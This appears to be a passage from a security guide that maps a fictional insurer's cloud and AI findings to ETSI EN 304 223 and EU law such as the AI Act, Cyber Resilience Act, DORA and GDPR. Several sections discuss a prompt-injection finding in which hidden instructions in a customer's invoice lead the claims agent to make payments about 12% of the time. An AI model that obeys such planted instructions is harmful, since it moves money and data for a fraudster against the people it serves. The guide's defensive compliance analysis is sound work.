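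Checking reports takes much of the available time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Some projects chose to receive unchecked reports. At curl, 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity, and nine were still unassessed. Severity labels in such reports also tend to be too high. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A team should reproduce an AI-generated finding and rescore it before adding it to the queue.

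At Verizon's 26%, a team with 100 known exploited flaws would leave 74 at least partly open. Mitigations such as the narrower role in F3 are especially valuable then, because they limit the damage from flaws the team hasn't reached or that have no patch yet.

### When to score again

A position in the queue is valid only while the facts behind it stay the same. These changes should trigger a new assessment:

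| Change | Example at the insurer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers begin to use a flaw | CISA adds F1 to its catalogue | CISA's deadline drops from 60 days to three, with a check for intruders |
| A system becomes reachable | Someone opens the inference server to the internet | F1's deadline drops from 60 days to three |
| Data moves | A data scientist copies the customer database into the test account | F6's expected loss rises from 0.6 to 6.6 |
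| An agent gains a power | The agent can now send letters containing customer data | F4's CVSS score rises from 8.3 to 9.3 |
| The model changes | The supplier releases an update | The 12% success rate no longer applies, so testers must repeat the tests |
| A retraining date approaches | The insurer plans a new claims model | The team must close F2 and check the data before that date |
| The team fixes something else | The team narrows the role in F3 | The expected losses from F1 and F4 fall |
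| A repair or mitigation lapses | An administrator restores an old server image | F1 is open again |

Cloud tools can detect many of these changes, including a new firewall rule or a role given wider permissions. The copied database is harder to notice, because no setting on the notebook server has changed and the scanner had already labelled F6 "critical". The insurer would need a tool that searches its accounts for personal data, or a rule that people must tell the security team before they move any. CERT/CC also recommends reassessing an agent's powers periodically, which would catch changes that nobody reported.

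## Mapping cloud findings onto the European AI security standard

The insurer's team now knows what to fix first, but auditors and large customers usually want to know which requirements of a recognised standard the company isn't meeting. To answer them, the team needs to map each finding to a numbered requirement.

The European standard for AI security is EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI, a standards body based in France, adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. EN 304 223 creates no legal duty by itself, and the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected with it.

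### The structure of EN 304 223

The standard has 13 principles, spread over five phases of an AI system's life, with 72 numbered provisions under them. For example, 5.4.1-1 is the first provision in clause 5.4.1, which covers updates. Provisions with "shall" are binding on anyone who claims to conform, while those with only "should" are recommendations.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" | With "should" only |
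|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 to 4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5 to 9 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11 and 12 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

ETSI (2025) gave the same total of 72 for the technical specification that preceded the standard. Some provisions contain both "shall" and "should". Under provision 5.1.3-1, for instance, organisations "shall" analyse threats to their systems but "should" review that analysis regularly. A mapping therefore has to record which sentence of a provision each finding concerns.

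ETSI divides most of the duties among three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data it uses. One organisation can hold several roles, and the insurer holds all three because it retrains the claims model, runs the agent and controls the claims records. Naming the role is still useful inside one company because a different team usually does each job.

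### Five steps from a finding to a provision

1. **State what the finding shows.** "Every identity in the account can write to this bucket" is a fact about a setting. "Our training data is insecure" is a conclusion, and the scanner hasn't established it.
2. **Confirm that the finding affects an AI asset.** The inventory that 5.2.1-1 requires is the place to check. A bucket's name may not reveal that a model trains on its contents.
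3. **Find the provision.** The title of a principle is too broad to map to, so the team has to compare the finding with the wording of individual provisions.
4. **Name the responsible party.** This is the role named in the provision, and then the team that fills it.
5. **Record the strength of the evidence.** The finding may prove a breach, give partial evidence of one, or say nothing about whether anyone has met the requirement.

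Scanner results are more useful for proving breaches of the standard than conformity with it. A scan can show that the agent's logging is off, but if logging is on, the scan doesn't show that the logs record everything an investigator would need.

### The insurer's six findings

| Finding | Provision | Requirement in brief | Responsible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, flaw in the inference server | 5.4.1-1 | Developers provide patches and operators deliver them | System operator | Partial |
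| F2, writable training data | 5.2.2-3 | Separate development environments with least privilege | Developer | Proves a breach |
| F2, writable training data | 5.2.1-4 | Protection of sensitive data against unauthorised access | Data custodian | Partial |
| F3, over-broad role | 5.1.2-6 | Only the permissions the AI system needs | Developer and system operator | Proves a breach, with a list of what the agent needs |
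| F4, prompt injection | 5.1.2-2 | A system that withstands attacks | Developer and system operator | Partial |
| F4, if unresolved | 5.1.3-2 | Warnings to operators and end-users | Developer, then system operator | Nothing: the duty applies, but the finding doesn't show whether anyone met it |
| F5, disabled logs | 5.4.2-1 | Logs of system and user actions | System operator | Proves a breach |
| F6, open notebook | None | | | No AI asset affected |

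F1, an unapplied patch, maps to 5.4.1-1, which covers supplying patches. Developers shall provide them where possible and notify operators, who shall deliver them to end-users. The claims agent's users never install anything, so the insurer delivers the patch by installing it on its own server. The provision sets no deadline, and a scanner would report F1 identically a day or a year after the patch came out, so the team should add the patch's release date to the record. Under 5.1.3-1.3, operators may weigh the cost of a control against their risk tolerance, so a written decision to wait for the next maintenance window could be consistent with the standard.

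The two provisions for F2 require the team to prove different things. Provision 5.2.2-3 requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that ensure separation and least privilege. Every identity in the account, including the live claims agent's role, can write to the training bucket, so those controls are missing. For 5.2.1-4, someone first has to decide which access is unauthorised. The bucket's policy technically authorises everyone. The data custodian probably never approved that, but the scanner has no record of what the custodian approved.

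A cross-reference in 5.2.1-4 points to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause covers the supply chain. The rules on access and separate environments are in 5.2.2. The reference may be a mistake by ETSI, and a team that followed it without reading further would map F2 to the wrong principle.

For F3, the scanner can show what the role is allowed to read but not what the agent needs. The insurer already knows that the agent needs only the vector store and payments, so permission to read every database goes beyond what 5.1.2-6 allows. The team should file the list of needed permissions with the scan result, because both are needed to show that the role violates the provision. The provision also requires a risk assessment of the permissions, which no scan can supply.

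F4 is the hardest row to judge. Under 5.1.2-2, developers and operators must design and build AI systems that can resist attacks, but ETSI gives no acceptable failure rate. If a single successful injection counted as a breach, probably no system built on a language model could conform. ETSI acknowledges in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems after all controls. But the requirement applies to the whole system, not only to the model. If a clerk had to approve each payment, an injected instruction might do no harm even if the model obeyed it. At present no control prevents such an instruction from triggering a payment, and the insurer would struggle to defend that design. "Partial evidence" is still the accurate entry, with the 12% success rate and the missing approval step noted beside it.

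F4 has no complete fix, so it also triggers 5.1.3-2, which requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve and operators to pass the information on to end-users. The first notice stays inside the insurer, but the second may have to reach customers, since ETSI counts consumers who use a system as end-users. A detailed warning would show fraudsters what to try. ETSI only recommends detail ("should"), so the insurer can give customers a general warning and its own staff a full one.

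F5, which the scanner labelled "low", is the clearest case. Prompts are user actions and tool calls are system actions, so 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log both. The team should first check that no other log holds the same record. The payment system presumably logs each payment, but not the document that led the agent to make it.

F6 maps to no provision in the standard as long as the test account is empty. If data scientists started tuning models on the notebook server, it would become a development environment under 5.2.2-3, and an open connection to the internet would contradict that provision. An auditor checking only this standard would have no reason to mention the server today, even though an attacker is more likely to get into it than into anything else on the list.

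### How much of the standard a scanner can check

The same method can be applied to all 72 provisions instead of six findings. The count below covers scanners that read cloud settings, permissions and software versions, but not tests of model behaviour. It uses this rule:

- A scanner **can prove a breach** if some result it could return would contradict the provision's wording, given only a label saying what the asset is, such as "training data".
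- It can give **partial evidence** if a result would make a breach more likely but a person has to add another fact.
- It can say **nothing** if no result bears on the provision, or if a result shows only that the duty applies.

| Phase | Can prove a breach | Partial evidence | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 5 (5.1.2-2, 5.1.2-3, 5.1.2-6, 5.1.3-4, 5.1.4-4) | 21 |
| Development | 3 (5.2.1-4, 5.2.1-4.2, 5.2.2-3) | 8 (5.2.1-1, 5.2.1-2, 5.2.1-3.1, 5.2.1-4.1, 5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-2, 5.2.3-1, 5.2.4-3) | 20 |
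| Deployment | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Maintenance | 1 (5.4.2-1) | 3 (5.4.1-1, 5.4.2-2, 5.4.2-4) | 4 |
| End of life | 0 | 2 (5.5.1-1, 5.5.1-2) | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 18 | 50 |

A scanner could prove the four breaches by finding training data open to the public, confidential model weights with no protection, private training data in a live environment, and disabled logs. A missing backup (5.2.1-3.1) is only partial evidence, since the company may keep a copy elsewhere. A public model interface with no request limit (5.2.2-2) is also partial evidence, since another control may do the same job.

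The 50 provisions that a scanner cannot assess include all five on staff training, those on threat modelling, incident plans and supplier checks, and nearly all of those on what operators must tell users. The results are similar for the 49 binding provisions alone. A scanner can prove a breach of 4 of them, and it can provide partial evidence on 12 and no evidence on 33.

Another reader would place some provisions differently. For example, a missing input filter counts here as partial evidence for both 5.1.2-2 and 5.2.1-4.1, but a stricter reader might disregard it. Such changes would move a few provisions between columns, but a scanner still couldn't assess a training programme.

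Model testing fills part of the gap. The report that produced F4 counts against the insurer under 5.1.2-2, but it can also help the insurer meet 5.2.5-2, which requires operators to test a system before they deploy it. It helps only if the tests took place before the agent went live.

### ETSI's requirements for AI computing platforms

In May 2026 ETSI published TS 104 033, *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*, a specification for designers of the platforms that AI systems run on. It covers the hardware, operating software and management tools, mainly in data centres and edge computing. Annex F is an official mapping from EN 304 223 to the platform's requirements.

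The annex lists 19 of the 72 provisions. Five of them, all from the deployment phase, share a general note instead of a link to a particular clause. The other 14, except 5.2.1-3 on disaster recovery plans, are among the 22 provisions on which a cloud scanner can provide some evidence. The overlap is unsurprising, because a scanner inspects much of what a platform designer builds.

ETSI labels the annex normative, so it is part of the specification's requirements. But every row that links to a particular clause uses "should" for the platform's compliance, so the annex adds no binding duty, although many of the clauses it points to contain "shall".

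One row links 5.2.2-3, the provision on separate environments, to two platform clauses. The first, on access control, requires least privilege, bans remote access with full administrator rights, and restricts resources to parties whose identity and authorisation the platform has verified. The second requires the platform to isolate accelerators, the specialised chips that run models, so that no customer can use chips allocated to another or exceed its own quota.

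A cloud provider could meet both clauses while F2 stayed open. Every identity that can write to the insurer's bucket has logged in properly, and the insurer's own policy authorises it. Isolating the chips has no effect on a storage bucket. The provider might give the insurer a certificate covering both clauses, but the certificate would not cover how the insurer set its permissions.

A second row links 5.4.2-1, on logging, to the platform's requirements for secure audit. The platform shall provide information about events affecting AI assets and shall protect the logs from unauthorised access. It should also prevent anyone from changing recorded entries. For F5, the provider may offer all of this while the insurer has switched the logs off. The platform clause goes further than the provision it supports, since 5.4.2-1 doesn't mention protecting logs. A finding that any employee could delete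 the agent's logs would therefore conflict more directly with the platform clause than with 5.4.2-1.

Annex F treats the platform as a system operator. In the insurer's case, this means two organisations have the same role, one for the platform and one for the claims agent, so the record in the fourth step of the procedure should name the company as well as the role.

The annex has no row for 5.4.1-1, 5.1.2-6 or 5.1.3-2, so it doesn't help with F1, F3 or the duty to warn people about F4. It doesn't cover F3 because a platform designer can't know which databases a customer's agent needs.

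### The conformance guide

EN 304 223 refers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against the standard's provisions. ETSI doesn't appear to have published TS 104 216. It was not among the four recent documents shown on the committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, in July 2026. Such a short list isn't conclusive, but no public text seems to be available either.

Nobody outside the drafting group can therefore say what evidence will satisfy TS 104 216. A scanner's output might be enough for 5.4.2-1, or an assessor might have to trigger an action and find it in the log. The standard might also set a pass mark for attacks like F4.

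ETSI has written such a guide before, for internet-connected consumer devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes TS 103 701, which gives makers and testers a method for checking these devices against ETSI's baseline. Germany's federal cybersecurity office said the guide makes test results comparable. Without an equivalent for AI, two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same claims agent.

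Two other ETSI publications are related but don't fill the gap. ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for automated and continuous conformity assessment of AI systems. It covers how to keep checking a system as it changes, and addresses quality, safety and transparency as well as security. ETSI also announced a report that will apply the principles of EN 304 223 to generative AI, focusing on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. Those topics don't include how often an agent may obey a hidden instruction.

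Until the guide appears, the insurer can keep a file for each row of its mapping. The file should hold the scan result and its date, any facts a person added, and the reasoning that links them to the provision. An assessor who disagrees can then identify exactly which part they dispute.

### How scanners store the links

Prowler, the open-source scanner, keeps each standard in a text file that lists its requirements and the checks linked to them. An entry for the logging provision could look like this, with invented attributes and an invented check name:

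```json
{
  "id": "5.4.2-1",
  "description": "System Operators shall log system and user actions ...",
  "attributes": {
    "Role": "System Operator",
    "Evidence": "Can prove a breach"
  },
  "checks": {
    "aws": ["agent_logging_enabled"],
    "azure": []
  }
}
```

Prowler asks contributors to include every requirement of a standard and to leave the list of checks empty for those that no check can automate. By the count above, a file for EN 304 223 would have 50 entries with empty lists. A requirement fails if any check linked to it fails for any resource. The file can record that a check gives only partial evidence, but this does not affect the verdict, so F1 and F5 would appear as equal failures.

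When Prowler loads the file, it doesn't verify that each named check exists, so a misspelled name produces a requirement with no findings instead of a warning. A requirement can also pass wrongly if someone has made a check too lenient. In Prowler's example, a rule requires companies to disable credentials unused for 45 days. If a user changes the check's limit to 120 days, a key idle for 90 days passes. Since version 5.32.0, the file can specify the loosest setting that a requirement allows, and Prowler fails the requirement if the scan used a looser one.

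At least one commercial product includes a mapping to EN 304 223. SandboxAQ's *AI compliance impact report* lists the standard among the four frameworks that its AQtive Guard software covers. According to SandboxAQ's *AI‑SPM framework mapping and scoring*, the company's security team manually links technical rules to broad categories and leaves out purely organisational ones. A category is "healthy" if it has no critical or high finding, and the score is the percentage of healthy categories among those with at least one linked rule.

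Suppose AQtive Guard gave the insurer's findings the same severity labels as the insurer's scanner, and used the standard's five phases as its categories. F1 (critical) would make maintenance unhealthy, and F2 (high) would make development unhealthy. Fixing those two would bring the score to 100%, even though the agent's role could still read every database (F3, medium) and the logs would still be off (F5, low). Both remaining findings are proven breaches of binding provisions. SandboxAQ says the score is not a determination of compliance.

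A company's score also depends on the denominator. Prowler's guide divides by the total number of requirements, so a company that passed every possible check for EN 304 223 would score 22 out of 72, or 31%. SandboxAQ's method would give the same company 100%.

Other large products don't seem to cover the standard yet. Datadog's *Supported Frameworks* includes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but not EN 304 223. In June 2026 Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported linking its AI configuration rules to "all existing AI standards", but the five documents it named don't include EN 304 223. Prowler's documentation doesn't name the standard either, although its full catalogue includes frameworks that the documentation doesn't name. Prowler's closest equivalent may be the AWS AI Security Framework, which *prowler-cloud/prowler 5.29.0* added. A team using one of these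 scanners would probably have to write the EN 304 223 file itself.

### Why the number of provisions doesn't measure urgency

Sorting findings by how many provisions a tool maps them to would give the insurer a poorly prioritised queue.

| Finding | Provisions touched | Expected yearly loss removed by a complete fix |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 1.45 |
| F2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| F3 | 1 | 5.3 |
| F4 | 2 | 8.7 |
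| F5 | 1 | None of its own |
| F6 | 0 | 0.6 |

F2 maps to twice as many provisions as F3, but fixing F3 removes almost nine times as much expected loss. F6 would rank last, although the team can shut the notebook down in a minute.

The number of unmet provisions depends partly on how ETSI divided its text. Staff training has five provisions, while the duty to limit an AI system's permissions has one. By this count, a company without a training programme would appear five times worse off than a company whose agent can read everything.

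It also depends on who does the mapping. The table maps F5 to one provision, but a generous mapper could add the developer's audit trail (5.1.2-3) and the analysis of logs (5.4.2-2), which would put F5 first. People who maintain mappings know this problem. skills.sh's *prowler-compliance* (2026), a set of instructions for working on Prowler's files, lists "padded tangential check mappings" among the faults to repair.

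The number also does not reflect scale. One writable bucket touches the same two provisions as forty. Prowler (2026) introduced a combined view for companies with several cloud providers, in which a failure at one provider marks the requirement as failed across the whole infrastructure, whether the cause is a forgotten test machine or the main customer database.

The mapping works better as an extra column in the queue, which the team consults when it faces an external deadline. If the insurer faces an audit against EN 304 223 next month, F5 should move up, because it is a proven breach and the team can fix it by changing a setting.

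## Which findings touch European law

EN 304 223 is voluntary, but the European Union has binding laws on the security of AI systems and digital products. These laws can require a company to show that it has suitable defences, or to report an attack within hours.

### What Article 15(5) requires

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The insurer is the provider of its claims agent because it built the agent for its own use.

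Article 15(5) covers cybersecurity. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's defences have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a pre-trained component
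- inputs designed to make the model err, known as adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data
- flaws in the model itself

The article sets no severity score above which a provider must act, and no deadline for fixing anything.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I.

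A high-risk system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Whether the claims agent is high-risk

The insurance entry in Annex III covers AI systems intended to assess individuals' risk and set their prices in life and health insurance. *High risk AI in financial services*, the law firm William Fry's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, puts systems used solely for claims management outside that category. The insurer's agent only checks and pays claims, so it probably isn't high-risk, and Article 15(5) wouldn't apply to it.

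Any of these facts could change the answer:

| New fact | Entry in Annex III |
|---|---|
| The insurer uses the agent's output to set a customer's life or health premium | Risk assessment and pricing in insurance |
| The agent decides claims on behalf of a public health scheme | Eligibility for essential public benefits |
| The agent judges claimants' emotions from their faces in a video | Emotion recognition |

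Calling the system a fraud detector wouldn't necessarily keep it from being classed as high-risk. William Fry points out that the draft guidelines exclude fraud detection from the credit-scoring category but not from the life and health insurance pricing category. A pricing system that also looks for fraud stays high-risk unless the fraud detection is really a separate system with its own purpose.

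A provider can also argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. Providers can't make this argument for systems that profile people. A provider that does make it must document its reasoning before putting the system into use, and the authorities can ask to see it.

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines the Commission issued on 19 May 2026 are not binding but will probably become a benchmark for the authorities. The insurer should therefore record what the agent is for and who uses its output. A scanner won't detect that someone in the pricing department has started reading the agent's notes on customers, because no cloud setting has to change.

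### Draft standard prEN 18282

A provider that falls under Article 15(5) needs to know what counts as a suitable defence. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on this, prEN 18282, at the Commission's request. The draft of May 2026, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), takes a provider through seven stages:

1. **Circumstances:** describe how and where the system operates, and list the assets that matter for its security.
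2. **Vulnerabilities:** identify weaknesses specific to AI.
3. **Threats:** identify attacks specific to AI, and link them to the weaknesses.
4. **Risks:** decide which risks are relevant and which to accept.
5. **Measures:** choose defences against the attacks and flaws named in Article 15(5).
6. **Testing:** test resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, and apply acceptance criteria.
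7. **Documentation:** record the results of all the earlier stages.

In the fourth stage, the insurer could reuse some of its earlier work, because the draft defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of a loss or disruption and its probability, which is close to the insurer's expected loss. But the AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the team would have to add harms that cost the insurer nothing, such as a customer being denied payment for treatment because a model was poisoned.

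### Which of the six findings the draft covers

The draft covers only AI-specific security. According to its introduction, conventional security requirements for the underlying infrastructure still apply but are outside its scope. The free preview omits Annex D, which contains a binding list of AI-specific assets. The German standards body DIN sells the full draft from €149.80. The definitions in the preview are enough to sort the findings provisionally, assuming for now that the claims agent is high-risk.

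| Finding | In the draft's scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F1, flaw in the inference server | Probably not | Ordinary software flaw, although in an AI component |
| F2, writable training data | Yes | Allows data poisoning |
| F3, over-broad role | Not by itself | Conventional permission, but narrowing it limits the damage from F4 |
| F4, prompt injection | Yes | The draft defines it as an attack |
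| F5, disabled logs | Partly | Detecting AI-specific attacks depends on monitoring |
| F6, open notebook | No | No AI system affected |

F1 shows the difficulty with this boundary. The draft standard defines an "inference component" as the part that runs a trained model, and the insurer's server does this. But a flaw that lets strangers run commands could occur in any server, so it belongs to conventional security. The opening requirement of Article 15(5) does not exclude such flaws. An intruder who used F1 to replace the model's weights would alter the system's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability. A provider could therefore follow the whole standard and still breach the article through F1.

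F2 also starts with a conventional mistake, a storage permission, but it allows data poisoning, which Article 15(5) names. The draft's definition of data poisoning covers data the system uses when it answers, including retrieved documents, so tampering with the insurer's vector store would count too.

F4, in which a dishonest customer hides instructions in an invoice, partly fits two definitions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the instructions to the system as input. In indirect injection, the attacker places them in data that the system processes later, such as a document. The indirect definition fits better because the instructions are inside a document, but the insurer should test both routes.

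The draft devotes little space to flaws like F4. Its part on threats to generative AI begins on page 35 and the next clause begins on page 36, while data poisoning takes up most of three pages. The acceptance criteria for testing share a page with several other headings, so they probably don't include a pass mark detailed enough to settle whether 12 successes in 100 is too many. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. For F4, the provider could have a clerk approve payments instead of using a filter that catches every injection.

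The public enquiry on the draft ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). No final standard seems to have followed yet, as the page still listed only the May draft in early November.

A weakness that reviewers found in the draft of prEN 18282 this summer could survive into the first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up a group of AI standards so they would be available by the end of 2026. If the enquiry on one of these standards is positive, they skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. They didn't list the standards in their announcement, but prEN 18282 is part of the same programme.

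### Presumption of conformity

Following a standard gives a provider a legal advantage only if the standard is "harmonised" and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called presumption of conformity. An authority can still prove otherwise, but the provider does not have to justify each design choice from scratch. Harmonised standards remain voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to show that it meets the law.

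EN 304 223 almost certainly doesn't carry this presumption for Article 15. A harmonised standard must be developed at the Commission's request, and the Commission sent its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's standard lists no directive or regulation, which is consistent with this. The insurer can still use its EN 304 223 mapping as evidence of good practice.

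The standard prEN 18282 also doesn't carry the presumption of conformity while it is a draft. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced it had published the reference for EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI systems. That standard helps with a provider's internal procedures, but following it doesn't show that a system can resist data poisoning.

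Even after the Commission publishes a reference to the finished EN 18282, the presumption of conformity will cover only what the standard covers. It would help the insurer with F2 and F4, but for F1 the insurer would need other evidence, such as its patching records.

### Who has to report what

Unlike the requirements in Article 15(5), reporting duties begin when an event occurs. None of the insurer's six findings must be reported to an authority merely because a scanner or tester recorded it. If someone exploits one of them, several laws could apply at once.

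| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer of a digital product | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in the product | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | National incident response team and the EU agency ENISA |
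| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer of a digital product | Severe incident affecting the product's security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report one month later | Same as above |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential and important organisations in listed sectors | Incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report one month later | National incident response team or authority |
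| DORA, Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major incident affecting computer systems | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of learning of it; second report 72 hours later; final report a month after that | Financial supervisor |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
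| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation that decides why and how personal data is used | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority |

The deadlines generally start when the organisation becomes aware of the event. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also requires the organisation to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.

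NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, lists banking but not insurance among its sectors. The insurer comes under DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. The insurer doesn't sell its claims agent, so for F1 the duty to report falls on the company that makes the inference server. But the insurer may have duties of its own if it gives customers an app for uploading claims. The app could be a product under the Act, which treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it and the product's maker designed it. The claims agent might then be covered too, so the insurer should ask a lawyer before assuming the Act binds only its suppliers.

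The July amendment to the AI Act did not change the start date of the reporting duty in Article 73, but it postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The duty will therefore have practical effect only from December 2027. Companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it will usually report to the AI Office, though there are exceptions, including one for certain systems from financial institutions.

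Some of these rules may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports. It also proposed limiting GDPR notifications to high-risk breaches and extending their deadline to 96 hours. The insurer should check the text in force when it writes its incident plan.

### When a low score becomes urgent

The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report a flaw doesn't depend on its severity, so evidence of exploitation can override the flaw's place in the queue. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must report a flaw with a CVSS score of 3.5 once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw, but it doesn't have to report one that scores 9.3 if nobody has exploited it.

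Suppose the maker of the insurer's inference server has scheduled a fix for such a flaw in its next quarterly release. At 09:00 on a Monday, a customer sends the maker proof that an intruder used the flaw to read other users' requests.

| Time | What the maker must have done |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Sent an early warning |
| Thursday, 09:00 | Sent a fuller notification, including any measures users can take |
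| 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Sent the final report |

The maker must also inform affected users. The duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market by then.

Public attack code shows that an attack is possible, and a high EPSS score indicates that one is likely, but neither shows that anyone has exploited the vulnerability. An entry in CISA's catalogue is stronger evidence of exploitation, although CISA also counts failed attempts. The team should record what the evidence is and when it arrived, because the reporting deadline may run from that time.

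The insurer has its own deadlines. If the intruder read requests containing customers' medical letters, the insurer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It must also decide whether the incident is major under DORA, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the data lost.

Sending another customer's records to the attacker through F4 would be a personal data breach, but a false payment alone wouldn't be. F2 could lead to a breach even if nobody read anything, because the training bucket holds copies of past claims and the GDPR's definition includes unlawful alteration of personal data.

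F5, which the scanner labelled "low", becomes a serious handicap when the insurer has to report a breach. The data protection authority will want to know roughly how many people the breach affects and what data it involves. Without a record of tool calls, the insurer may be unable to say which customers' files the agent opened. It can send the details in stages, but it can't postpone the first notification until it has reconstructed the attack.

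### Products under both Acts

Some products are both high-risk AI systems and digital products under the Cyber Resilience Act. To spare manufacturers from proving the same things twice, Article 12 of that Act lets them use one assessment for both. The July amendment added the same rule to the AI Act as Article 42(3). A high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if three conditions hold:

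- the product meets the essential security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act
- the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet that Act's requirements
- the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the product meets the law, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires

Because of the third condition, this isn't an automatic exemption. A manufacturer could have encrypted connections, secure updates and a good patching process, yet never have considered data poisoning. Its declaration wouldn't demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. Article 15 also covers accuracy and robustness, which remain separate duties.

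This route could fill the gap that prEN 18282 leaves around F1, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary software flaws. But its essential requirements don't apply until 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's new date for Annex III systems. The supporting standards are also only beginning to appear, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first to 18 November 2026.

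### A monitoring product prepares for the Cyber Resilience Act

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, describe what this preparation involves for a small manufacturer. Clone Systems, a security company in Cyprus, makes SEUXDR, a product that collects security logs from customers' machines and raises alerts. A language model reads the alerts and can choose a response for the affected machine to carry out. Six engineers began the work in October 2025 and followed six steps:

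1. Decide what belongs to the product and which class of the Act it falls into.
2. Register the product and its components as assets.
3. Collect evidence from five scanning tools and from existing records, such as penetration tests.
4. Link each risk to controls, policies and the Act's objectives.
5. List the gaps, each with an owner, a due date and a test for closing it.
6. Export the reports that management needs for its decision on conformity.

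The engineers found that the first step, setting the boundary, mattered most. They included the central manager, the AI component and the software on customers' machines, but left out the customers' operating systems and log sources. Changing that boundary partway through was the mistake that set them back most.

| Item | Used in the project | Available in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 30 | 104 templates |
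| General controls | 55 | 132 |
| AI controls | 10 | Not stated |
| Policies | 25 | 48 |
| Objectives of the Act | 27 | 42 |

The project therefore used 65 controls in all. The AI part of the product accounted for only 4 of the 30 risks but needed 14 controls, as many as any other area. The engineers could file a configuration export and screenshots as evidence for weak passwords, but for the AI's actions they needed decision logs, records of human approval, a test of the off switch and a plan for reversing a bad action.

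Most gaps were in the paperwork. The product usually had the control, but nobody had approved the policy or filed the evidence. The engineers also rehearsed an Article 14 report for a fictional exploited flaw. They finished well within 24 hours, but discovered that only one person had an account on the reporting portal, nobody had written a template for telling customers, and nobody had agreed on a process for legal approval.

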